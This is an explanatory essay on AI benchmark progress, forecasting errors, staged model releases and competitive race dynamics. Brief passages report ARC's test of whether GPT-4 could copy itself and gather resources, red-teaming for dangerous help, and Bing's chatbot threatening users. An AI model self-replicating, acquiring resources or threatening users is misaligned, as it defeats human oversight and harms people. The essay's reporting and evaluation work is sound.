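The history of MATH is the most instructive of the four, because its creators predicted slow progress and explained why. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 competition problems that require a written answer, so guessing helps very little. The researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best model, a version of GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, got 6.9%.

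Increasing model size barely improved scores. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, so Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters and concluded that the field needed new methods.

Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started from PaLM, which scored 8.8%. Further training on web pages and scientific papers containing mathematics raised the score to 33.6%. The team then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which added almost 17 points. Even without this voting,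 a Minerva model with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1%, higher than an ordinary PaLM more than 60 times its size.

Minerva also wrote out its working before giving an answer, which had lowered GPT-2's and GPT-3's scores on MATH. The warning about size was correct, since PaLM without the extra training still scored below 9%, but the new methods arrived much sooner than almost anyone expected.

### Did benchmarks fall faster and faster?

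The best-known evidence that AI was speeding up comes from Dynabench, a project to build tests that change as models improve. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), researchers took about 18 years to reach human scores on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took about six years on ImageNet and about one on GLUE.

The project's paper, by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this comparison into a widely copied chart. It puts every benchmark on the same scale, which Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* explains in a later update:

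scaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

This linear scale sets the best system's score when a benchmark came out at −1 and the human score at 0. On MMLU, those two scores were 48.9 and 89.8. Chinchilla was at −0.54 after 18 months, and GPT-4 was at −0.08 after 30. The first 18 months closed 46% of the gap, and the next 12 months closed another 46%.

The scaling makes the curves easy to compare, but it does not make the tests equally hard. Benchmark designers decide how far beyond current systems to set a test, and machines will soon pass one that they can nearly pass on the first day. GLUE's designers also built it from existing datasets, some more than ten years old, so researchers had been working on those tasks well before the one-year period began.

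Results on one of GLUE's older tasks show that the speed-up was nevertheless partly real. In Recognizing Textual Entailment, which uses data from contests held in the 2000s, a system must judge whether one passage implies another. Wang and colleagues reported that performance on the same questions rose from about 56%, close to chance, when GLUE launched to 86.3% in mid-2019.

The time models took to reach human scores did not keep shrinking, though. On SuperGLUE, models came close to the human score within about a year but took well over a year to pass it. These dates seem to contradict a Contextual AI post, which has the same lead author as the Dynabench paper and states that models beat SuperGLUE even faster than GLUE. GPT-4 was still below the expert estimate on MMLU two and a half years after that test appeared. Researchers had responded to early saturation by writing harder tests, and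 the post describes the newer curves as slightly less steep.

Progress also varied across a wider sample of benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that performance grew steadily on some benchmarks, stalled on others, and on some stalled for years before a sudden burst. It also found that a sizeable share of new language tests moved quickly towards saturation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) extended the Dynabench comparison to 2024 and found that on some recent benchmarks models quickly went from poor results to beating people, often experts. The fall from 18 years to one fairly describes three famous tests, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long the next one will last.

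### Why high scores overstated ability

Models often learned shortcuts. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference test, a program reads two sentences and decides whether one implies the other. A model could do well after reading only one of them, because the people who wrote the examples had left clues in their choice of words. In one kind of test about pictures, the answer to a question beginning "how many" was often "2". Meta AI gives both examples. A model that relies on such clues will fail when they disappear.

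Kiela and colleagues describe tests made of examples that people wrote to fool the models. Systems that scored above 90% on two standard inference tests could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of one such test, where guessing gives 33%. In other experiments, adding one sentence to a passage misled a question-answering program, and changing a single letter could change how a program classified a text. These results show weak robustness, meaning that the systems worked badly on unusual or deliberately altered inputs. The 50% figure doesn't measure accuracy in ordinary use, because the test-writers had picked examples that earlier models got wrong.

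The human scores were also less reliable than they looked. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined how SuperGLUE's creators had measured human performance. For six of the tasks, workers recruited online practised on 30 examples, and then five of them voted on the answer to each of 100 test questions. If people score 90% on a sample of 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Averaging eight such tasks would reduce this to about one point, which is still twice DeBERTa's lead. By early 2021 machines and online workers were roughly level on SuperGLUE, and the gap was too small to tell which was better.

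Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so that it recalls answers instead of working them out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and judged 13.8% of them contaminated. When the researchers reworded questions to refer to things indirectly, six recent models scored 7 points lower on average and nearly 20 points lower in law and ethics. They estimated that contamination added between 3 and 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. This is a serious problem when comparing models a few points apart, but it cannot explain a rise from 44% to 86%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems in training, and that OpenAI scored each exam with and without them and published the lower result. GPT-4 still scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam,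 compared with around the 10th for GPT-3.5.

The rising benchmark scores are good evidence that systems improved rapidly on the tested tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether somebody could safely rely on them. Lewkowycz and colleagues marked Minerva's solutions by the final answer alone, so a solution could count as correct even if its reasoning was bad. GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations and then work out (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticised the habit of treating GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress, when each was a collection of particular tasks in English.

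### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected similar cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. If such jumps are common, tests on small models give developers little warning of what larger ones will be able to do.

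Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

P(correct) = p^L

For a ten-token answer, raising a model's accuracy on each token from 50% to 80% lifts its chance of a perfect answer from 0.1% to 11%. Raising it to 95% lifts that chance to 60%. The model's accuracy on each token improves gradually, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero and then jumps. A multiple-choice test can have a similar effect, because the model gets no credit for giving the right option more probability until that option is the most probable.

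The MMLU results offer some support for the gradual view. The researchers tested no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the rise may have been less abrupt than it looks. UnifiedQA, which had extra training on answering questions, scored about 29% with 60 million parameters and 49% with 11 billion, so small models must have been able to learn some of the relevant ability.

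The practical problem remains even with a smoother score. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a user who needs working code cares about p^L rather than p. A developer could in principle track p in small models and calculate when whole answers will start to come out right, but only for tasks that someone has thought to measure. The critics are probably right that few abilities appear without earlier gradual improvement, but a developer may still discover one only after releasing the model.

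### The forecasting contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose group had helped to create MMLU and MATH, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prizes of $5,000 per question by predicting the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 they did as follows:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
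| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Recognising deliberately altered pictures | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

Ajeya Cotra reports in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had expected about 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, an expert who knew the benchmark well, had thought even that figure surprisingly high, so his own forecast would have been worse. The contest software limited how uncertain forecasters could be, which made their misses look more extreme. This limit was not the main cause of the misses, however, since a team of experienced forecasters working without it also expected slower progress than occurred.

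The MATH result depended on timing. Google published Minerva one day before the contest's deadline. If the paper had come out two days later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The MMLU result is better evidence that they underestimated progress, because Chinchilla's score was three months old by the deadline and already higher than the 63.4% they expected for June 2023. The test with altered pictures was the only one of the four that measured robustness, and the only one on which progress was slower than forecast.

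The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. Four concerned AI benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad:

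| Outcome | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have gotten all four forecasts wrong, so these errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones. General caution about technology doesn't explain them, because the participants overestimated direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air. They expected it to reach at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

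The experts and superforecasters did about equally well across all the resolved questions, and neither group's individual members beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The institute found no consistent link between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. The misses on AI are a reason to distrust confident predictions that progress will be slow, but they don't show which participants were right about catastrophe.

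Forecasts of benchmark scores have since improved. Cotra reports that the results for 2023 fell comfortably inside the range Steinhardt himself had predicted. In a survey of 421 people about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI, which reviewed the survey, found larger errors in both directions on other tests. But *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that a January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too low in early March.

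### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 and again in mid-2022, AI Impacts asked researchers to predict when machines would reach various milestones. Cotra judges the 2016 predictions reasonably accurate overall, though AI generally advanced more slowly than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. The researchers expected AI to be able to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it could do so in 2021. The 2022 predictions were worse. Respondents thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT, released a few months later, could write one.

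AI Impacts received 738 replies to its 2022 survey, about 17% of the people it had asked. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016. Answers varied widely, with 48% of respondents giving at least 10% and a quarter giving zero.

The survey's estimates of extinction risk are rough. When AI Impacts asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median probability was 5%. Other respondents were asked only about that outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording or chance must have affected the answers. People who worry about extinction may also have been more willing to reply. The survey shows that many researchers took the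 possibility seriously before ChatGPT, but not how likely extinction is. The same group's poor record on essays is a reason not to rely on the dates it predicted.

### The promises that failed

Driverless cars, by contrast, arrived later than some had predicted. In the mid-2010s, carmakers and journalists often gave 2020 as the year when they would be common. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019, and then postponed it. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did open a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. This showed that the technology could work in one carefully chosen place, years before it was available in most others.

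Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, made the best-known wrong prediction about jobs. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Following his advice would have worsened the shortage of doctors.

Hinton knew AI as well as anyone, so ignorance of it does not explain his error. People did not always underestimate AI before the surprises of 2022. A 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

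### Why tests outran forecasts and cars fell behind them

A wrong answer on a benchmark only lowers the score slightly. Minerva surprised researchers even though it failed half the problems in MATH and could try each one 64 times before answering. A car gets one attempt at a junction, and people won't accept one that handles only 95% of them. Driverless cars therefore have to cope with rare cases, such as a fallen load or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Benchmark averages are worst at measuring this ability, and robustness was also where the Hypermind forecasters were too optimistic.

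Even once a driverless car is safe, proving it takes a long time. American drivers cover very roughly 100 million miles for each road death. A driverless fleet that was exactly as dangerous would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of going 300 million miles without a death, so a company would need about that many miles with no deaths to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse than human drivers. Any major change to the software would weaken the evidence from earlier miles. By contrast, researchers can quickly mark thousands of MATH answers automatically and try an improved model the next day.

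Training data also mattered. Language models could learn from text that people had already put on the web, but companies had to collect driving data with vehicles, and dangerous situations are rare in it. Radiologists not only read scans but also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the result with other doctors and take responsibility for it. Matching a radiologist on one set of images is therefore not enough to replace one, which Hinton overlooked in his prediction.

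The people who underestimated test scores extended the trend in published results. For MATH, those results came from a few models and left out methods that nobody had yet combined. They also underestimated budgets. Both groups in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, and some participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years.

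Commercial software has behaved more like the tests than like physical products. The forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of that year, but Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Customers can adopt a chatbot in minutes and correct its mistakes themselves. How serious an error is and who catches it seem to predict the speed of deployment better than benchmark scores do.

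### Was this acceleration in the strict sense?

ImageNet results show no lasting rise in the rate of improvement. From 2010 to 2012, the winning error rate fell at a pace that would halve it in about two and a half years. It then halved about every 16 months until 2015, after which the pace slowed to three years per halving. Progress on a benchmark nearly always slows towards the end, because the remaining errors are hard cases or faulty labels. Switching to a new benchmark avoids that problem but changes the unit of measurement, so a point on MMLU cannot be compared with a point on GLUE.

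Two newer measures try to avoid this problem. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising faster in April 2024, well after ChatGPT's release. It then rose about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The 196-day average includes the recent fast years, so the pace before 2024 must have been slower than that. Other analysts have since put the recent doubling time at about four months. Task length grows by a factor of 3.6 in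 a year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four months.

Neither measure is strong evidence about the years before 2023. METR's series includes only a handful of models from that time, and most could not complete tasks that take a person more than a minute. Still, in both measures the clearest acceleration came in 2024. AI improved very quickly between 2012 and 2022, with sudden gains on particular tasks, but nobody has shown that its general abilities improved at an increasing rate throughout. People who felt in 2022 that everything was speeding up were reacting partly to real surprises, such as Minerva, and partly to forecasts that had been too low.

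## How did research systems become products, and did competition shorten testing?

A stronger model does little good or harm outside the laboratory until somebody releases it. From 2019 onwards, developers tried several ways of releasing models, which differed most importantly in what a developer could do after a mistake. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, often called the weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If it instead keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet, it can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off.

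### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this a staged release. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. Larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI wanted to see how people used each one before releasing the next.

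OpenAI's staff spent the nine months testing the model for bias and watching websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Four outside institutions helped. Cornell University studied whether people believed disinformation written by language models, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could detect the model's writing. OpenAI's standard contract with such partners required a progress report every four weeks and let OpenAI block publication on safety grounds.

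Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but very few had an explicit plan and none seemed able to carry one out. The discussion had declined by mid-May. These findings are reassuring about amateurs, but they are weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who were the most capable of misusing the model and the hardest to observe.

OpenAI also could not keep the technology to itself for long. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, three months before OpenAI released its own full version, partly to show that it was possible. A student in Munich dropped a similar plan after talking to other researchers. EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI for giving a few journalists access to the full model while withholding it from the public. Some of those journalists wrote about a robot apocalypse.

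Nobody knows whether the staged release prevented any harm. GPT-2 could not reliably produce convincing messages without a person checking them, so a full release in February might well have caused no trouble. The delay did give OpenAI practice in studying misuse, and the company took a more restrictive approach with its next model.

### GPT-3 and Copilot

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. On 11 June it began offering the model, but only through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' programs send text to the model and receive its reply. Developers had to apply for access. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the model itself: the API would bring in money for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

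Before an application went live, OpenAI asked how risky it was, who would use it and how open-ended it was. A program that turned any request into unlimited text worried reviewers more than one with short outputs, content filters or a person checking the results. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries. OpenAI (2021) said this was possible because of its progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter.

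After about two years of running the API, OpenAI concluded that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". If so, longer testing inside the company would have missed much of it, and the ability to monitor users and cut them off was probably more useful than delaying release by another few months. But the API also earned OpenAI money and kept the model out of rivals' hands, so the decision to release the model this way is little evidence of what the company would do when safety and revenue conflicted.

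GitHub released Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, in a similar way. GitHub (2021) opened a "technical preview" with limited places on 29 June 2021. To test Copilot, GitHub had removed the contents of Python functions that already had good tests and asked it to fill them in. It got 43% right at the first attempt and 57% when allowed ten. GitHub's *Technical Preview* page warned that Copilot did not test its own suggestions, that the code might not run, and that people used it at their own risk.

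GitHub put Copilot on general sale on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). By then more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview, so they had done a large part of the testing. Although GitHub ran Copilot on its own servers and could have switched it off at any time, it could not have removed the suggestions that people had already copied into their programs.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

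In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in its image generator DALL-E 2, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Fixing one fault could create another, as when OpenAI filtered sexual material out of the training pictures and the model then produced fewer pictures of women in general.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It promised to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, starting on 18 May (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). A paid test version followed in July and brought in over a million users (OpenAI, 2022), and in September anyone could sign up. The company's filters blocked requests for violent, sexual or political pictures, and its staff and software checked for misuse.

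Stability AI and its partners moved much faster with Stable Diffusion. They had tested it with more than 10,000 people, who were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. In the second week of August 2022 they gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). They published the weights on 22 August, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). Even this short staged release did not go as planned, because the weights leaked 12 days after the developers first offered a version on their own servers, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

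Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards: a classifier that removed undesirable pictures, and a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use. Users could readily adjust the classifier. The model ran on an ordinary home graphics card, so Stability AI could not see what people made with it or stop them.

About five weeks later, OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes this to better filters and new ways of detecting misuse. The waiting list had also become a commercial handicap, since people could now generate pictures for free elsewhere. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure but does not prove it, because OpenAI had been widening access since April and might have opened DALL-E 2 that autumn anyway.

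### Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November 2022 Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific writing. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced that Galactica could generate a paper complete with references and formulas. It did, but many of the claims in its papers were false. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that the model's content filter refused requests about racism and AIDS. The filter screened for sensitive words, so it did not stop Galactica from inventing facts on other subjects.

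Meta's researchers paused the Galactica demonstration within three days. In a notice reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), they said the models would stay available to researchers. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, noted that anyone could still use the code. The pause therefore protected casual users who might have believed Galactica's output, but it would not have stopped a determined person from misusing the model.

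OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks after Meta's notice. Anyone in a supported country could open a free account. OpenAI used its existing filter to block some unsafe requests, warned that the filter would make mistakes, and asked users to report bad answers. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts, but OpenAI never had to take it down. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where invented references do the most damage. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and turn down some requests, and had presented it as a "low-key research preview", a phrase quoted by Semafor.

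### How long did the public wait?

The table counts calendar months from a developer's first public description of a system until anyone in a supported country could use it.

| System | First description | Open to the public | Months | Could the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 | No |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | November 2021 | 18 | Yes |
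| Copilot | June 2021 | June 2022 | 12 | Yes |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | 5 | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | August 2022 | Under 1 | No |
| Galactica | November 2022 | November 2022 | 0 | The demonstration only |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | November 2022 | 0 | Yes |

The wait fell from 18 months to nothing in two and a half years. Testing did not necessarily fall by as much, because a developer can test a system for months before announcing it, or announce it early and then do little testing before release. The technology behind ChatGPT was also less new than it appears in the table, since by November 2021 OpenAI was already offering customers early versions of InstructGPT, the model most closely related to it. But the shorter wait did leave outside researchers, journalists and officials less time to think about a system before it was open to all. They had a year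 and a half for GPT-3 and none for ChatGPT.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition could lead sensible developers to take risks that none of them wanted. They had in mind a future AI so powerful that the first team to build it would gain a decisive advantage. The model has four parts:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal probability.
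- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

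#### Two teams, worked through

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 are both completely safe, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each has a 50% chance of winning and therefore an expected payoff of 0.5.

Suppose one team cuts its safety to 0.9. The other team can then win only if it is more than 0.1 ahead in capability, which happens with probability 0.9²/2, or 40.5%. The less careful team wins the other 59.5% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or 0.536. Its rival has the same reason to cut safety, and then to cut it further.

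They stop when both reach a safety level of 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. Dropping to 0.4 would reduce a team's payoff to 0.238, and returning to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.243. Since neither team gains by changing its level alone, this is a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it was when both were careful.

The general formula follows from the same comparison. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

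s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
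| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Raising µ lowers the risk by making skill count for more and skipped precautions for less. The risk also falls when teams are less opposed to each other's success. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always when each team knows only its own capability.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, disaster becomes more likely when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. For example, if the enmity between two teams (e) is 1 and their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.3. Its rival could then draw level only by taking no precautions,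 which would make disaster certain. The leader takes fewer precautions as the gap narrows, so the closest races are the most dangerous.

#### What the result depends on

The percentages come from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured µ or e for a real company. Several of the assumptions fit the chatbots of 2022 badly. Coming second still had value, since several companies could sell similar products. A company could correct a mistake the following week. Precautions could also improve a product as well as slow a company down. OpenAI's training on human ratings made its models less likely to produce abuse and made them much better products. In a discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a reader similarly argued that developers would have to be safe in some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. The discussion also included a proposal to add a government regulator,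 which the model lacks.

These objections are weaker for the kind of AI that Armstrong and colleagues were writing about. If one system could give its owner a decisive advantage, second place might be worth very little, and there might be no chance to try again after a disaster. The model is still useful because it shows that a race can produce a bad result even if every team understands the danger and none is reckless by nature.

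### What the companies did

#### Google

Google is the best test of whether competition changes behaviour, because it had a chatbot before ChatGPT and chose not to release it widely. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, and in August 2022 began letting small groups of Americans try it in a few narrow demonstrations. That December, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up, according to CNBC.

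In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and reassigned teams to work on AI products. In January 2023 it reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, according to an internal presentation, and that the company planned to speed up reviews of whether new products were fair and ethical. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 22 months after announcing LaMDA.

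LaMDA had not become much safer in the two months after ChatGPT's release, but Google now had more to lose by waiting. Google had also learned how close its rival was, and such knowledge raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Google still took some precautions. It waited nearly four months after ChatGPT's release, used a waiting list and ran Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA. The reports are good evidence that competition shortened Google's reviews, but they do not show how much testing Google left out.

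#### The launch of ChatGPT

The New York Times reported in February 2023, citing people with knowledge of OpenAI, that the company's leaders had told staff in mid-November 2022 to prepare a chatbot for release. The staff had been getting ready to launch GPT-4 in early 2023. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also wanted users' feedback to improve GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after telling staff to prepare it.

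If the account is right, competition decided the release date. Some of the building and testing came before the 13 days, though. OpenAI updated a chatbot it already had, based on a model that had finished training months earlier, and it had already studied misuse of similar models through its API. The short preparation mattered more for problems that come with a mass audience, such as students handing in essays written by the chatbot. OpenAI hardly planned for those problems because nobody there expected so many users.

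Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022. It used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. It began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other available systems had narrowed. The delay of about a year shows that a company could hold back a product, but it did not slow the other companies.

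#### GPT-4's months of testing

OpenAI tested GPT-4, its strongest model, for longer than the release of ChatGPT would suggest. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's document on the model's risks, dates the start of launch preparations to early August 2022, about seven months before the release on 14 March 2023. It describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision. OpenAI had outside experts try to get dangerous help from the model, on subjects including weapons and computer break-ins, and then trained it to refuse many such requests. GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It scored around 60% on tests of factual accuracy, up from 30% for an earlier version.

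The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money or other resources without human help, and found that it could not. But ARC did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and ARC could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. According to GPT-4's system card, a reliable judgement would need experiments with the final version and with further training, but OpenAI released the model before anyone had done them.

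OpenAI also studied "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would provoke rivals into lowering their safety standards and moving faster. It recruited forecasters with good records and asked how changes to the launch would affect that risk. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI went ahead in March with a live online demonstration.

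There were arguments against delaying GPT-4. OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental, and waiting would have kept a useful product from customers while rivals caught up. Even so, it is striking that OpenAI identified the race as a danger, paid forecasters to estimate how to reduce it, and did not take the delay they favoured. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing and help if another careful project comes close to building AI that matches people across most work, but nobody thought GPT-4 met that condition.

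The public began using GPT-4 before the seven months of preparation were over. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023 and later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. Within days, long conversations had led the chatbot to threaten some users and declare its love for a journalist, and Microsoft limited their length. In 2024 Microsoft told the New York Times that it had run small tests with an early version in Bing before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed them. This is the clearest sign in this episode that a company skipped a check it had agreed to, although the check took place later. No serious harm from those tests is known.

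OpenAI tested GPT-4 privately for seven months before launch, while DALL-E 2 went to outside testers about two months before its announcement. The evidence therefore does not show that testing steadily became shorter. Competition had more effect on when companies released their systems, and on whether they waited for the last checks, than on how long they tested. It is harder to say how long OpenAI would have tested GPT-4 without rivals. A stronger model also needs more testing, so seven months could have been too short even though it was longer than before.

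### Do reputation, liability and customers reward caution?

Critics of the race argument reply that a careless company hurts itself because customers leave, courts award damages and its reputation suffers. In 2016, Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to repeat racist remarks. Meta had to withdraw its demonstration of Galactica. Uber suspended its tests of driverless cars after one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018. When an advertisement for Bard included a wrong answer about a telescope, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in one day.

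It is possible to add such a penalty to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose that a team which causes a disaster loses L, on top of losing its prize. With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the same comparison of gain and cost gives

s = 1/2 + L / (1 + L)

up to a maximum of 1. With no penalty, safety is 0.5, as before. If the penalty is half as large as the prize, safety rises to 0.83 and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. If it equals the prize, both teams choose complete safety. The race model is therefore very sensitive to liability, and its bleak result depends on leaving liability out.

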